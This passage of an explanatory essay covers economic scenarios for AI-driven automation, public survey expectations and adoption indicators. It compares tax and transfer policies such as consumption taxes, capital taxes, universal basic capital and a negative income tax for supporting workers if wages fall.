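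The model omits some forces that would make matters worse for workers. In it, a displaced office worker who finds a job in the other group immediately earns the full wage there, with no penalty for inexperience, and falling incomes never reduce consumer demand. Faster research could help workers, but it has almost no effect in the model. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI. Korinek and colleagues consider this a likely lower bound, since better ideas do not speed up automation in the model. By contrast, a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, a paper Korinek also worked on, reaches a singularity in six years. The difference comes mostly from which feedback loops each model includes.

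### What Americans expect

Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 to see which scenario matches public expectations. They asked when AI would match skilled professionals on eight tasks, from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery, and how widely people would use it. They also asked how much time AI would save, whether it would work alone, and how long displaced workers would need to find a job in a new occupation.

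The median respondent expected AI to be able to handle six of the eight tasks by 2030, but to do only 40 percent of the work it was capable of. Respondents typically thought that AI would cut the time for a suitable task by a third and that a displaced worker would need about eight months to find a job. But about 30 percent expected no time savings, and 49 percent expected AI to at least halve the time.

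With the survey answers as inputs, the model gives a median GDP gain of 8.6 percent and unemployment of 4.6 percent, close to the substantial scenario. The match is partly built in, because Korinek and colleagues used that scenario's values for everything the survey did not ask about, including the supply of capital. The results also cover only the 3,259 people who answered all five questions. The survey shows what people's beliefs about AI imply for the economy, but it is weak evidence about which scenario will happen.

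### Where the indicators stand

Korinek and colleagues give more detail on adoption than on any other indicator he proposed in 2023. In late 2025, 18 percent of US firms used AI, or 32 percent when weighted by employment. These figures overstate how much work AI does, since most adopters use it for only a few tasks. They estimate that AI had reached tasks making up 14 percent of the economy's work and, as of mid-2026, was performing about a tenth of that work, or 1.4 percent of all work. The 14 percent figure is based on how people use Claude and is conservative, because it leaves out tasks for which Claude is rarely used and counts assistance at half weight.

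In the extreme scenario, AI's share of all work must rise from 1.4 percent to 30 percent by 2030, while the modest scenario requires only 4 percent. The model's adoption curves put the share at the start of 2027 at about 1.6 percent in the modest scenario, 2.0 percent in the substantial one and 2.6 percent in the extreme one. Surveys of business adoption are probably too crude to tell these apart. By the start of 2028 the figures are roughly 2, 4 and 7.5 percent, which surveys might be able to distinguish. Figures like these could serve as the thresholds missing from the 2023 article, though they are only as reliable as the assumed curves.

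Estimates of how much AI raises productivity vary widely. Field trials and leading firms suggest gains of roughly 35 to 57 percent on a task, while an estimate from conversations with Claude implies that people complete tasks about five times as fast with AI. People already delegate much of this work outright. About half of the use of Claude's chat service looks like automation, as does about three-quarters of the use through its developer interface.

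AI has had muted effects on the US labor market so far, and studies disagree about whether starting wages in exposed occupations have suffered. Korinek and colleagues think AI's economic effects may stay small, or the country may be at the very beginning of a much more disruptive path. Their scenarios barely diverge before 2028, so calm labor data in 2026 are consistent with both possibilities. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios and say that none can be ruled out, but they think the answer may become clearer within a year or two.

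## What should governments prepare?

Korinek named only a few policies in the 2023 article. He suggested that governments reform their tax systems, expand social safety nets and introduce a small basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. Governments could increase the payment if wages fell. He gave no tax rates, payment levels or costs. He thought governments could afford to compensate workers because replacing scarce labor with machines raises output as well as lowering wages.

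In a rough calculation using the Korinek–Suh parameters, wages collapse while the capital stock is still near its starting level, as in the five-year scenario. Output per worker rises by 31 percent, from 2.14 to 2.80, while the wage falls from 1.40 to 0.50. Replacing the lost 0.90 would take 32 percent of output, a larger share than all US taxes today, which come to about 25 percent of GDP. The owners of capital could pay the full amount and still have nearly twice their original income. Growth of 18 percent a year would then halve the share of output needed in about four years.

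Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, pointed out that most social insurance depends on work. People earn a pension over decades of employment, claim unemployment benefits when they lose a job and, in many countries, get health coverage through an employer. If AGI disrupted labor markets, governments would need ways to distribute income that do not depend on work, such as a universal basic income. They would also have to raise more revenue from capital, or from new kinds of value-added tax, as social spending rose. Korinek described the compensation as a small share of rapidly rising output. That may be right in the long run, but on the figures above it would start at about a third of output.

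### Which taxes would still work?

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), Korinek and Lee Lockwood, a colleague at the University of Virginia, divide the transition into two stages and recommend a different main tax for each.

In the first stage, machines do most of the work but people are still the consumers. Korinek and Lockwood favor taxing consumption and returning money to everyone in equal payments, which makes the system progressive. They show that a constant consumption tax at rate τ is equivalent to taxing wages, and existing wealth once, at a rate of τ/(1+τ). They estimate that replacing all US taxes would take a consumption tax of about 37.5 percent, equivalent to a tax of about 27 percent on wages and, once, on existing wealth. If wages disappear, the tax on existing wealth remains. Because the rate is the same whenever people spend their money, a consumption tax doesn't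 discourage saving. A tax on the ordinary return to capital does, so Korinek and Lockwood would use it only as a backup if evasion or administrative problems kept consumption taxes too low.

In the second stage, consumption taxes no longer reach most of the economy, because AI systems, or a few extremely rich owners, reinvest nearly everything they earn. Korinek and Lockwood treat the AI capital stock like a growing forest and ask how much people should harvest each year. In their simplest case, the best annual tax on that capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent, so a more patient society would take less each year and let the capital grow. If people are less willing to accept low consumption now for more later, the tax rate rises to about 11 percent in the paper's example.

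They recommend taxing economic rents in both stages. A rent is income beyond what someone would need to undertake an activity, such as the return on unimproved land or a monopoly's excess profit, so taxing it does not reduce production. Rents are hard to distinguish from the reward for a risky investment that succeeded.

Popular proposals for AI taxes also fit into this framework. A tax on the tokens (small units of text) that consumers buy from an AI service is a consumption tax and suits the first stage. Taxes on robots or computing hardware discourage investment, so they mostly belong in the second. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), however, ranks a token tax as the least effective way to reduce inequality because AI software will be abundant and its share of output will fall. It favors spreading the ownership of scarcer forms of capital, or taxing that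 capital to fund a basic income. The disagreement is partly about goals, since Korinek and Lockwood give more weight to raising money without slowing growth.

They suggest that, before either stage begins, governments build up public ownership of AI through a sovereign wealth fund or give every citizen shares in AI companies, which they call universal basic capital. Shares pay modest returns if AI stalls and large ones if it transforms the economy, so legislators don't have to predict which scenario is coming. This fits Korinek's original proposal better than any of the taxes. However, share prices already reflect investors' hopes for AI, and a fund that bought at a peak could lose a lot of public money under business as usual.

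### A fiscal stress test

The table shows the revenue of a government that relies on a 30 percent tax on wages, under four combinations of labor share and GDP. GDP without AI is set at 100. The 45 percent share and the 32 percent gain in GDP match the extreme 2026 scenario; the last row is only illustrative. The final column shows the most that any wage tax could raise, using Korinek and Lockwood's formula *s*/(1+ε*s*). Here *s* is the labor share, and ε, assumed to be 0.5, measures how strongly people's working hours respond to their after-tax pay.

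| Case | Labor share | GDP | Revenue, % of GDP | Sum raised | Maximum revenue, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60% | 100 | 18% | 18.0 | 46% |
| Labor share falls, no extra growth | 45% | 100 | 13.5% | 13.5 | 37% |
| Labor share falls, GDP 32% higher | 45% | 132 | 13.5% | 17.8 | 37% |
| Near-full automation | 5% | 400 | 1.5% | 6.0 | 5% |

With the extra growth, the government raises almost the same sum as before. It could still pay the interest on its existing debt, but it could not fully fund anything whose cost rises with GDP. Without the extra growth, it loses a quarter of its revenue. As the labor share approaches zero, revenue from wage taxes becomes negligible relative to GDP at any tax rate.

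The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, is less worried. ITIF (2026) calculated that the US labor share would have to drop from 57 to about 52 percent in a single year for tax revenue to fall below the previous year's level, and ordinary growth would make up the loss a year later. Over the past 73 years, the share has declined by an average of only 0.1 percent a year. This is reassuring if the decline is slow, but in the five-year Korinek–Suh scenario the labor share falls from 66 to about 18 percent in roughly three years.

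### Does a smaller labor share make workers poorer?

The economist Alex Tabarrok applied the same arithmetic to workers' incomes in *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026), which he summarized on the blog Marginal Revolution. Total labor income is GDP multiplied by the labor share, so a smaller share of a much larger economy can be worth just as much. In Tabarrok's baseline, GDP per person grows 2 percent a year and workers receive 60 percent of it. If AI raised growth to 5 percent, the labor share could fall to about 45 percent after ten years and total labor income would still match the baseline. At 10 percent growth, the share could fall to 28 percent.

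He then worked out how large a transfer would keep workers as a group on their no-AI path under three views of AI:

| View | Annual growth | Labor share after ten years | Transfer needed, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI displaces few tasks and adds little productivity | 2.1% | 56.6% | 2.7% |
| AI also creates new tasks for people | 4.1% | 51.4% | None |
| AI displaces three-quarters of labor income | 10% | 22.9% | 5.3% |

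Tabarrok concluded that the compensation problem is surprisingly modest if growth is fast, but he acknowledged that redistribution would be very difficult if the labor share fell steeply while growth stayed ordinary. He pointed out that not all compensation has to be new spending. US federal payroll taxes raise about 6 percent of GDP, and the government could cut them and tax consumption instead.

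The extreme 2026 scenario supports his arithmetic, since total labor income hardly changes. But electricians and nurses gain a lot of income while office workers lose a lot. Korinek and colleagues estimate that restoring cognitive workers' total pay would cost about 9 percent of GDP, and say that compensation for technological change has no precedent on this scale.

Tabarrok replied in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (2026) that this makes the adjustment look too hard. Over ten years, much of it would happen as older accountants retired and young people trained as nurses instead. He also calculated that, with a labor share of 45 percent, each dollar of tax moved from labor to consumption would cut workers' net burden by 55 cents. His precedents for rapid support were US unemployment benefits, which reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020, and Britain's compensation of slaveowners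 after abolition, which cost roughly 5 percent of GDP.

These replies are weaker if the transition is fast. Tabarrok concedes that retirement and new entrants would do little by 2030. The 55-cent figure assumes that workers' share of consumption equals their share of income. If owners of capital save much more of their income than workers do, workers pay a larger share of the consumption tax and gain less from the switch. Both precedents also involved well under 9 percent of GDP, and Britain's was a one-time settlement.

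Compensation could be hardest to finance when AI is disruptive but not especially productive. A footnote in the 2026 paper describes a variant that combines moderately strong AI with aggressive replacement of workers and scarce capital. In that variant, GDP rises by only 7.2 percent, total labor income falls by 4.3 percent of what GDP would be without AI, and compensating cognitive workers would use up 84 percent of the gains.

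Full automation is a bigger problem for Tabarrok's argument, because growth and the labor share are no longer independent. In the main Korinek–Suh model, the wage after the collapse stays at 0.50 however large the economy becomes, so the labor share falls about as fast as output grows. At the moment of collapse, output is up 31 percent, almost the same gain as in the extreme 2026 scenario, but total wages are down 64 percent. Tabarrok's point about affordability is more convincing. Ten years into the five-year scenario, with output growing about 18 percent a year after the collapse, keeping workers on a path of 2 percent annual wage growth would take roughly 14 percent of output. That share is far higher than Tabarrok's 5.3 percent, but it would keep shrinking.

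### Protecting wages directly

Governments could also try to keep wages up by reserving some jobs for people. In 2023 Korinek gave priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. In the 2024 essay he listed other reasons why people might keep working after AGI. Some are temporary, such as the time it takes to build robots, or patients' distrust of machines. Doctors and lawyers might remain as a "human veneer", passing on an AI's advice. Others could last longer, including the wish for a therapist who has felt pain, the appeal of watching human athletes, and the need for people to judge whether AI systems behave as people want. Korinek expected many of these niches to shrink.

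Reserved jobs do little to support the average wage unless there are very many of them or machines are very plentiful, as they eventually become in the burst-of-automation scenario. Until then, pay for the reserved jobs collapses too, because anyone can compete for them. A licensing system could protect the people who already hold these jobs, but at the expense of everyone else. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* describes a similar outcome, in which wages remain a significant share of income only because a few top entertainers earn so much, while the share going to everyone else keeps falling.

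Governments could instead influence which technologies companies develop. Korinek and Lockwood cite earlier work by Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz showing that a tax on robots can encourage firms to invest in tools that make workers more productive. This works only while labor has substantial value. Once wages have collapsed, governments have to rely on taxes and transfers.

The most drastic option is to slow automation. In Proposition 12 of the 2024 paper, Korinek and Suh consider a planner who does this from about year 14. Wages keep growing, but output eventually becomes a tiny fraction of what it could have been, because the slower growth compounds. For example, after 30 years, an economy growing 8 percent a year instead of 18 is less than a tenth the size it would have been. Starting around year 14 would also be far too late for the five-year scenario.

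A planner could not just maximize the wage each year either. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the model's equations imply that for any capital stock *K* per worker, the wage peaks when machines do a share 1 − 1/√(1+*K*) of tasks. At that share, a machine earns a quarter of what it would under full automation, or 0.125 a year in the paper's calibration. The household needs 0.14 to keep replacing worn-out machines, so the capital stock would shrink and wages would eventually fall. To keep wages growing, the planner has to allow more automation than today's workers would choose.

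If transfers are reliable, permanently slowing automation is a poor choice, because a modest tax on the much larger economy that automation would produce could eventually give workers more than the wages a slowdown would protect. The case for a permanent slowdown depends on the risk that the owners of capital would stop paying. Workers can withhold their labor while employers still need it, but people who live on transfers have no such leverage. A temporary delay is easier to defend, since it would give governments time to set up taxes and payments.

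### A negative income tax

Google DeepMind's paper *Economic Policy for AGI* compares 24 labor, welfare and tax policies across outcomes ranging from mild disruption to an economy with almost no human work. It recommends a "least regret" strategy that phases policies in, centered on a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy. An automated, multi-agent procedure produced the assessments, so they are closer to structured judgments than to measurements of the policies' effects. In a separate DeepMind essay with the same title, Jacobs and Imas (2026) evaluate 11 policies on criteria that include feasibility and robustness across scenarios.

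A negative income tax pays people with low incomes and reduces the payment as they earn more. If the guarantee is $12,000 a year and the government withdraws 50 cents for each dollar earned, someone with no income receives $12,000, someone who earns $10,000 receives $7,000, and someone who earns $24,000 or more receives nothing. A basic income financed by a flat tax can leave everyone with the same final income, but it sends money to people who then pay it back in tax.

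This feature could make the policy a good choice under uncertainty. It costs relatively little while wages are high and expands automatically if they fall, whereas legislators would have to vote to enlarge Korinek's small basic income. But the policy provides only a floor and does not fully replace lost wages. If a worker's pay fell from $40,000 to $14,400, the same 64 percent drop as in the Korinek–Suh collapse, the program in the example above would pay $4,800, less than a fifth of the loss. It would also need funding from a source other than wage taxes, because its cost would be highest when those taxes raised the least.

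Existing programs could help in milder scenarios. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* recommends wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. It also cites Germany's *Kurzarbeit*, which subsidizes workers whose employers cut their hours and helped Germany avoid rising unemployment in the 2008 financial crisis. *Kurzarbeit* suits a recession better than permanent automation because it preserves jobs in the expectation that demand for them will return. However, research cited in the article suggests that up to 90 percent of job losses from automation occur in the first year of a recession, so support may have to expand quickly.

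### Practical objections

**Political feasibility.** Korinek and Stiglitz (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications*, wrote that economists set themselves "too easy a goal" if they show that technology can make everyone better off but not how to make that happen. Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, thinks the tools already exist, since most people in any society are not working at a given time and welfare states already have ways to support them. Agreement to pay from those who own the new wealth would be harder to get. OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund and higher taxes on capital gains and AI earnings, according to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, but it is much easier to support a tax in a policy paper than to accept one in legislation. Retirees would also resist consumption taxes, because they paid income tax on their savings and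 would pay again when they spent them. Korinek warned in 2024 that AGI could concentrate economic power enough to undermine democratic institutions, which is a reason to set up the taxes before they are needed, while workers still have bargaining power.

**Mobile capital.** Korinek and Lockwood model a single closed economy. In practice, if a country taxed AI capital at 4 percent a year, companies could build their data centers elsewhere. Taxes on consumption and land are harder to escape, because governments collect consumption taxes where customers live and land cannot move. In *Token Taxes*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a surcharge on AI use at the point of sale, which could in principle also reach a foreign provider's customers. In the second stage, however, governments would probably need to agree on a minimum tax, because the capital being taxed would serve few consumers.

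A country without AI firms could lose wages to automation while the profits went abroad. Korinek noted that many developing countries rely on their advantage in labor-intensive industries, which AI may devalue, and that no established global institution could redistribute income between countries on a large scale. Taxing AI services locally would recover some revenue, but it would not give these countries a claim on foreign profits. Governments with savings could buy shares in foreign AI companies through a wealth fund. Poorer governments would depend on aid or a new international agreement, so the argument that governments could afford to support people who lose wages is weakest where people have the fewest other resources.

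**Preparing for a scenario that never comes.** Most economists don't expect AI to transform the economy soon. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) describes a survey in which economists and AI experts predicted growth close to today's rate and a moderate decline in labor force participation. Even when asked to assume extremely rapid AI progress by 2030, they predicted annual growth of only 3.5 percent by 2050, with roughly 10 million fewer jobs and the richest tenth holding 80 percent of wealth. Such modest growth and high inequality would make redistribution harder than in Korinek's AGI scenarios.

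Some preparations cost far more than others. Paying every US adult $100 a month would cost around $320 billion a year, or about 1 percent of GDP, which is a lot for a precaution. Building a system that could send such payments at short notice would cost far less, and so would improving the collection of consumption taxes or learning to identify monopoly profits. These measures would be useful even under business as usual. Tawil (2026) likewise argues in *The AI Labor Debate* that the case for starting now does not depend on knowing how AI will affect work. By contrast, permanently slowing automation would sacrifice growth even if wages never collapsed.
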